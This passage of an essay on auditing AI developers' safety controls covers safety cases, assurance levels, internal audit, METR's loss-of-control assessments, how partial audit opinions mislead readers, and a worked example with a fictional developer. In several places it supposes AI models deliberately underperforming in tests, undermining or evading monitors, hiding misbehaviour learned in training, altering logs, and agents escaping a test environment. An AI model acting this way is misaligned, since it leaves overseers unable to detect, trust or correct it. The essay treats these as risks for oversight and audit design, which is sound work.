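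At least four factors contributed to the Hugging Face incident: the switched-off classifiers, the flawed download service, the rewards for probing and the alarms that didn't stop the tests. Perhaps the attack would have happened without one of these, but testing controls in pairs could easily have missed the risk. It makes sense for an auditor to begin with pairs, but passing those tests doesn't show that larger combinations are safe.

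### Giving an opinion on the overall argument

Tests and hazard analyses each produce one kind of evidence. In a safety case, a developer combines all the evidence into a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades.

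Larkfield might start with the claim that its agents are very unlikely to cause serious damage this year. It could support this with three further claims: agents seldom try anything dangerous, the monitor catches most attempts, and staff stop those attempts in time. Larkfield would set out its evidence and assumptions for each claim. An auditor could then give an opinion on whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the three claims together support the first.

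This brings interactions into scope because omitting a control leaves a visible gap in the argument. If Larkfield's argument needs the refusal training to work but the auditor may not examine it, the auditor can't accept the top claim. The auditor would also have to check whether the three supporting claims are true at the same time. For example, the monitor might catch most attempts by last year's agents but miss those by the new ones.

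OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring in one place.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A second person looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid. If a new problem, such as a newly found security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan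 for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is perhaps the most useful part for addressing interactions, because its writer doesn't have to defend any single layer. The plan for pausing also partly answers the objection about rapid change, because it treats the safety case as valid only while its assumptions hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend treating audit findings the same way.

But the proposal has clear limits. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that, at each stage from research to release, it evaluates whether the combined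 protections are sufficient. This is the right thing to evaluate, but OpenAI is doing the evaluation itself.

Apollo Research may provide part of an outside answer through its work at OpenAI, which is meant to complement the safety cases, according to thezvi. Among other things, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. It will also assess a claim on which that one depends, that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If monitors can't detect it, a record without attempts may only mean that nobody noticed them. Because Apollo plans to cover both claims in the same report, it will be well placed to point out this dependence.

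Safety cases can fail badly even when their scope is wide enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably began when escaped fuel touched a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company as independent adviser. The safety case should have identified this kind of interaction, between the fuel system and the hot pipes, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the work.

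The argument is even harder to make for AI because the system may affect the evidence about itself. Anthropic's *safety cases* considers a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it is able to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. A safety case for such a model can't simply add up test results and monitoring records.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early for outsiders to talk about verifying and auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that the model learned in training to do well on them.

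A safety case would at least require a developer to make such claims. It wouldn't supply the missing methods, so an auditor might find the argument well organised but have to disclaim an opinion on its most important step. That disclaimer would be more informative than a clean opinion on the classifier, because readers would learn where evidence is lacking.

A safety case can also leave out interactions between a developer's controls and its customers' products. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) places the duty to explain why a system is safe enough on frontier developers, not on companies that build products with their models. If a customer's translation tool changes requests before they reach Larkfield's classifier, that interaction might not be included in a safety case by either company.

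### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. Under their proposal, auditors would look at digital systems, computing hardware and governance, since risk comes from the way these three interact. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each of these risks, auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

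The second AI Assurance Level, the near-term goal for leading companies, calls for more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a more holistic view of its risks. Auditors at any level should be free to set their own criteria and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Under these terms, an auditor who found that nobody answers the monitor's alarms could trace the problem to the contractor responsible without a new agreement. The audit then produces conclusions with a stated level of confidence and conditions under which they lapse.

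Under the proposal, individual audits may concentrate on particular areas, as long as all the audits together cover everything. But full coverage by separate auditors can reproduce the problem at Larkfield, where two auditors each excused one weakness in billing by pointing to the other's control. Someone has to compare the findings, so the proposal would work better if each developer had to name a lead auditor to do it.

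Brundage and colleagues accept that one firm may not have all the necessary skills, and suggest subcontractors and consortia. Financial auditors already work this way when they hire a specialist to value a mine or a pension fund. Bringing in specialists helps with scarce expertise only if they talk to each other, because a consortium can produce good separate assessments without reaching a joint conclusion.

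To protect secrets, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI system summarise information that can't be shared directly. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get only a redacted version. This addresses the company's legitimate fear of leaks, but outsiders still can't check the auditor's reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's redactions to the November report frustrated METR's critics, who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

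### Internal audit

Some of these difficulties are smaller for people who already work at the company. An internal audit team examines an organisation's controls, risks and governance and reports directly to the board. Most listed companies and banks have one. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers extends beyond narrow technical areas to the whole organisation, and they consider how internal audit could fill that gap.

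The team would begin with the developer's main risks and draw up a plan for the board to approve. The team could examine models, the technical systems around them, governance (such as who can stop a release), or all three together. Gomez and colleagues compare these options using judgement rather than measurement.

| What the team examines | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
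|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Slowly | High | Medium |

The comparison suggests a sensible reply to the objections about cost and rapid change, which is that a team does not have to examine everything equally often. At Larkfield, the team could retest the classifier with every release, check access to the log every few months, and review the board committee once a year.

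The last row is more doubtful. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about all three levels to last, because if one level has a problem, the others can detect it or compensate for it. But a finding about last spring's model can go out of date even if the board committee hasn't changed. As with any compensating control, the team would also need evidence that the other levels would catch the problem.

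The other weakness of internal audit is its limited independence. Internal auditors may have wide access to records and staff, but their employer pays them, and the public seldom sees their reports. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. At Larkfield, that executive could compare the specialists' assumptions about the monitor and the classifier. An external auditor could then test the internal team's work and use some of it, which would also save money.

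### METR's proposal on loss of control

METR has proposed a way for developers to produce evidence about one kind of risk, that humans lose control of AI systems, and share it with the public. It has three parts:

- On alignment, analysts study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.
- On control, they ask whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
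- On research, they estimate how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

These questions span several of the controls usually listed. An auditor who examines only the monitor cannot work out whether Larkfield's agents could get away with serious harm, because the answer also depends on the log, the test environment, the staff on call and what the agents can do. The question about training covers a particular interaction, in which one control makes another look better than it is. If training has taught Larkfield's models to hide their misbehaviour, a fall in reported incidents doesn't show that they misbehave less. The answer to the third question indicates roughly how soon the first two answers will be out of date.

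An audit based on METR's three questions would cover Larkfield's monitor and its isolated test environment, both of which the company left out of its own audit. It would not show how well the classifier keeps customers from getting help with a biological weapon. Larkfield would need a separate assessment for that, and someone would need to ask what the two assessments have in common.

METR's completed assessments suggest this work is feasible but slow, since the question about research alone took 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says six people from METR are getting much the same access to its offices and researchers as its employees. This should help, though access still depends on company policy.

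There may not be enough people to do these audits. A statement haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced". They are struggling to build tests fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR's reliance on donations protects its independence but may make it harder to keep up with demand. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. They also propose a formal accreditation programme, which could bring in security and hazard specialists who have never worked in AI.

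## How should an opinion on part of a developer's controls be worded?

Until auditors have the staff and access to examine a developer's controls together, many opinions will cover only some of them. The wording of such an opinion partly determines how much it misleads readers. Researchers have tested how people interpret similar reports, mostly on sustainability, where companies often pay for limited assurance or a check on selected topics.

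### How readers take limited assurance

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Each participant read a fictional electronics manufacturer's account of its water use and an auditor's report that gave either reasonable or limited assurance. They then rated their confidence that the account was fair, accurate and complete.

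The students had less confidence under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, so they noticed the difference. But they still trusted the account with limited assurance more than the auditors did. This gap disappeared under reasonable assurance. The students also thought better of managers who chose reasonable assurance, while the auditors' view of the managers did not depend on that choice.

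Real readers may do worse than these students, because visitors to Larkfield's website won't be tested on the type of assurance before they read on. Bhaskar and colleagues made participants answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and gave them feedback on wrong answers.

Better wording can help readers understand how much assurance a report gives. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* describes an experiment on sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in a limited assurance report with those in a reasonable assurance report. Participants couldn't tell the two levels apart without these sentences, but understood the difference better when both reports included them. When only the limited assurance report included them, as the rules then required, only participants who knew more about assurance could tell the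 levels apart.

In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants who saw a standalone auditor's report on sustainability made higher investment judgments when it gave limited assurance than when it gave reasonable assurance. An auditor therefore can't rely on the term "limited assurance" to warn readers that the assurance is weaker.

### How readers take a partial scope

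Larkfield's audit is partial because it leaves out some controls, whatever its level of assurance. Baier, Göttsche and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good To Be True*, studied this kind of omission with 157 postgraduate business students in Germany and Australia, who read extracts from a fictional textile company's sustainability report. In some versions, the auditor had checked the topics that mattered most to the company and its stakeholders, and in others only less important ones. Some students saw a green tick beside each checked topic, while others had to read the auditor's report to find out which topics the auditor had checked.

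The auditor's checking of the important topics made the company's report more credible to students when there were no ticks, but less credible when there were. Baier and colleagues think the students mistook the conspicuous marking for an attempt to mislead them, and advise companies not to make the marking more explicit.

That would be poor advice for Larkfield's auditor. This experiment measured how credible the report seemed, but an auditor should care whether readers know what the audit covered. Baier and colleagues describe an older experiment that shows the danger of leaving the audit's coverage unclear. Hodge (2001) gave participants audited accounts and an unaudited letter to shareholders. The participants mistook the letter for audited information and gave it too much credit.

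*Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* reports the closest test of an exclusion statement. Participants read an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure considered essential for reasonable assurance, and some expressly excluded it. Neither version significantly changed participants' confidence. If readers of Larkfield's report behave the same way, a sentence on page four about the isolated test environment will have little effect on their confidence.

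These findings apply only partly to technical readers. None of the experiments concerned AI, and most of the participants were students or investors. An engineer at one of Larkfield's customers would probably ask sooner than an MBA student whether the monitor's log is complete. But knowledge of assurance was what helped in the experiment on contrasting sentences, and a good engineer may have none and might mistake "reasonable assurance" for a reliability figure. It would be unwise to assume effects of the same size here, but the studies do give reason to put an exclusion next to the conclusion and explain why the exclusion matters.

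### HireVue's account of its audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to examine one use of that software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) says the work was "not a comprehensive audit", did not cover assessments designed for particular clients, and concerned a use that was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on whether it had made promised improvements.

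But ORCAA's first main finding was broad: "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this sentence in its January press release and replaced "The" with "[HireVue]". In ORCAA's report, "the assessments" most naturally means the ready-made ones ORCAA had examined. With the company's name in front, the sentence could cover everything HireVue sells. The press release did identify the assessment ORCAA had audited, but called it "a representative use case".

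Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, for example, calls the audit "highly limited" and notes that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms, said HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

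HireVue replied that it had published the report and that its press release specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company was open to an audit of its whole process, but ORCAA asked to focus on a single use. She said they chose one that overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. HireVue's chief executive also disputed the charge of misrepresentation, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. O'Neil said she could not comment. Her colleague Jacob Appel thought the lack of legal standards had contributed to the complaints.

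HireVue can easily defend the audit's narrow scope, since ORCAA wanted it. The press release is harder to defend. Its word "representative" conflicts with ORCAA's own caveat, and VentureBeat reported that people had to sign a legal agreement before they could read the report. ORCAA could have prevented some of the trouble by stating the limits in the finding itself. A finding that began "The ready-made assessments for early-career candidates" would have been much harder to present as broader than it was.

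### Warnings from firms that sell audits

In *Schellman CEO* (November 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the SOC 2 auditor Schellman, warned of the same problem under the White House accord. If major risks fall outside an evaluator's scope, she wrote, customers "might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". She wants reports to make their scope, limitations and material findings clear. Three days later, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assurance firm, called for rules for auditors.

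Both firms have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and minimum qualifications could keep out cheaper or newer competitors. Sullivan's article is introduced with the argument that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. That interest is a reason for caution about the firms' views on who should qualify as an auditor, but it hardly affects the warning about narrow findings, which the HireVue dispute supports.

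### A misleading opinion

The two opinions below are illustrations, with invented results. Suppose Larkfield's auditor has examined the classifier and the monitor on the public service from July to December, and writes this:

> **Independent audit of Larkfield's AI safety**
>
> We examined Larkfield's key safety controls and found them robust. In our opinion, the controls are effective and provide reasonable assurance that nobody can use Larkfield's models to cause serious harm. Certain other matters were outside our scope.

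| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Larkfield's AI safety" | The auditor examined two controls out of four. |
| "key safety controls" | Readers can't tell which controls these are, and may assume that any others are minor. |
| "robust" | None of the audit's criteria defines this word. |
| "are effective" | The tests covered particular versions from July to December, but the present tense suggests that the result still holds. |
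| "reasonable assurance that nobody can…" | The auditor tested the controls on listed requests and planted violations. Preventing serious harm also depends on the refusal training, the test environment and how all four controls work together. |
| "Certain other matters" | The auditor names neither the missing controls nor the reason they matter. |

Larkfield could also quote the first two sentences and leave out the third.

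### The same opinion, rewritten

> **Two of Larkfield's four main safety controls, July to December 2026**
>
> We examined Larkfield's classifier (version 4.2) and monitor (version 2.0) as they ran with the model Lark-3 on the public service from 1 July to 31 December 2026. In our opinion, which we give with reasonable assurance, both controls met Larkfield's criteria for them in all material respects. We did not examine Lark-3's refusal training or the isolated test environment, so we give no opinion on those controls, on how the four work together, or on whether Larkfield is safe. In each of six monthly tests, the classifier blocked at least 1,912 of the 2,000 forbidden requests in Larkfield's test set, and the criterion was 1,900. We traced 500 customer requests, and all of them had passed through the classifier. Two people had approved every change to its settings. The monitor halted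 at least 364 of the 400 violations that we planted each month, and the criterion was 360. We know of two ways the controls we did not examine could affect these results. Up to 88 of the 2,000 requests got past the classifier, and we do not know how many of those Lark-3 would refuse. Models in the isolated test environment use the same storage service as the monitor's log, and we do not know whether they could alter the log. Anyone who applies our results to real use also relies on four assumptions, of which we tested three.

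| Assumption | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' harmful requests resemble those in the test set | Compared the set with 300 harmful requests from Larkfield's records | 21 used disguises missing from the set |
| The log records everything an agent does | Compared the log with separate records of 60 tasks | No missing actions |
| An engineer investigates before restarting a halted agent | Held 20 surprise drills | The engineer did so in 19 |
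| Lark-3 reveals its plans as clearly in real violations as in planted ones | Did not test this, because it depends on training outside the scope | Unknown |

> Readers should not rely on this opinion for the current service if Larkfield has retrained or replaced Lark-3, changed either control, moved the log or given its agents a new tool, or if an attack has got past both controls. Larkfield has agreed to announce any of these events within two days on the page where it publishes this report.

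The most important exclusions are in the same paragraph as the conclusion, because the experiments suggest that readers may overlook them elsewhere. They are also specific, so readers learn what the auditor can't conclude without the missing controls, much as the contrasting sentences explained what limited assurance lacked.

The auditor reports the failed drill and the 21 unfamiliar disguises because they could matter to a customer, even though neither breaches Larkfield's criteria and the opinion is favourable. If 200 of the 300 requests had used unfamiliar disguises, the auditor should have asked whether the test set was a suitable criterion.

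The shared storage service needs similar care. The auditor can accept this gap only because separate records showed that the log was complete in the sample. Without those records, excluding the test environment would have restricted the audit of the monitor, and a clean opinion on the monitor would have been wrong.

The auditor can't watch for every change that would put the opinion out of date, so the contract has to make Larkfield announce them.

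The contract should also cover how Larkfield quotes the opinion. Larkfield could agree to quote the opening paragraph in full or not at all, and the auditor could keep the right to publicly correct a misleading summary. According to Brookings, Northeastern University researchers negotiated a similar right when they audited another hiring company, Pymetrics. They could report publicly on their work, but the company's code and data remained confidential.

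### Which kind of report should the auditor give?

The rewritten opinion suits a narrow claim for which the auditor has enough evidence. Other facts call for a different report, or none.

| Deciding fact | Auditor's choice | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| The claim concerns only the selected controls, and the auditor can test everything needed to support it | Opinion on the parts alone | The classifier blocks 95 per cent of a fixed test set |
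| The claim depends on another organisation's control, and readers can get evidence about that control elsewhere | Conditional opinion, as in SOC 2 | A cloud company with its own audit report stores the log |
| The claim depends on a control that the developer runs and could open to the auditor | Wider scope | Larkfield wants to claim that customers can't get help with a biological weapon, which also depends on refusal training |
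| No suitable criteria exist for judging the result, but the auditor can still count or observe something useful | Findings without an opinion, as in agreed-upon procedures | Specialists attack the refusal training for 200 hours, and the auditor reports what got through |
| Evidence about a control within the scope is missing, and the possible effects are pervasive | Disclaimer of opinion | Larkfield agrees to an audit of the classifier and then withholds its logs |
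| The scope has no rational purpose or would mislead readers, and the developer won't change it | Refusal of the work | Larkfield leaves out the test environment because agents have escaped from it, and plans to advertise the company as safe |

An auditor should first consider refusing the engagement, because careful wording can't repair one that the client designed to mislead. An auditor who learns of the escapes only after starting work should consider whether to continue.

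The hardest choice is often between a conditional opinion and a wider scope. A condition is useful only if somebody can check it. ANS's customers can ask for Azure's audit report, but Larkfield's customers cannot find out whether the refusal training works. If the auditor wrote "provided that the refusal training is effective", readers would have to trust Larkfield on the point they wanted an auditor to check. The auditor should therefore ask to examine the refusal training. If Larkfield refuses, it is better to make only the narrow claim about the test set than to make the broad claim with a condition that nobody can check.

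### Is a report with so many conditions any use?

A director on Larkfield's board might object that the rewritten opinion doesn't help them decide whether to release the next model. A regulator with reports from six developers might not have time to compare dozens of assumptions. The experiments strengthen this objection, because if an express exclusion barely affects readers' confidence, a longer list may protect the auditor from blame more than it informs anyone.

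But in a shorter report, the auditor would be claiming something they hadn't tested. Suppose the auditor cuts the opinion to "Larkfield's monitor works". The board could assume this covers a new model, Lark-4, and release it based on tests of Lark-3. Lark-4 might write less of its planning into its reasoning, and the monitor would then miss more. If the opinion had included its conditions, the board would have known to repeat the tests before releasing Lark-4.

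An auditor can keep the conditions in the report and still make it easier to use, so that directors and regulators don't need to study all 500 traced requests. Directors could read the opening paragraph, the untested assumption and the list of changes that would make the opinion no longer useful, and leave the rest to their technical staff. A regulator could require every developer's auditor to use the same headings, so that anyone comparing reports would notice if one left out the test environment.

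A board can also use the conditions in an opinion to decide what to ask for next. The classifier let through 88 of the 2,000 test requests, and the auditor doesn't know how many of those Lark-3 would refuse. Larkfield could let the auditor send them to Lark-3 and count the refusals. If Lark-3 refused 80 of them, 8 of the 2,000 would get past both controls, or 0.4 per cent. If it refused only 20, the figure would be 68, or 3.4 per cent. This small extension of the scope would replace a condition with a number, though the number would apply only to that test set.

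The objection holds for some reports. If the auditor had been unable to test the log, the alarms or the access records, they could have concluded only that the monitor works if everything around it does. A board could do very little with that opinion. In that case, the auditor should insist on a wider scope, report findings without an opinion, or turn down the work. Deleting the conditions would make the report easier to read, but the board would know no more about the monitor.
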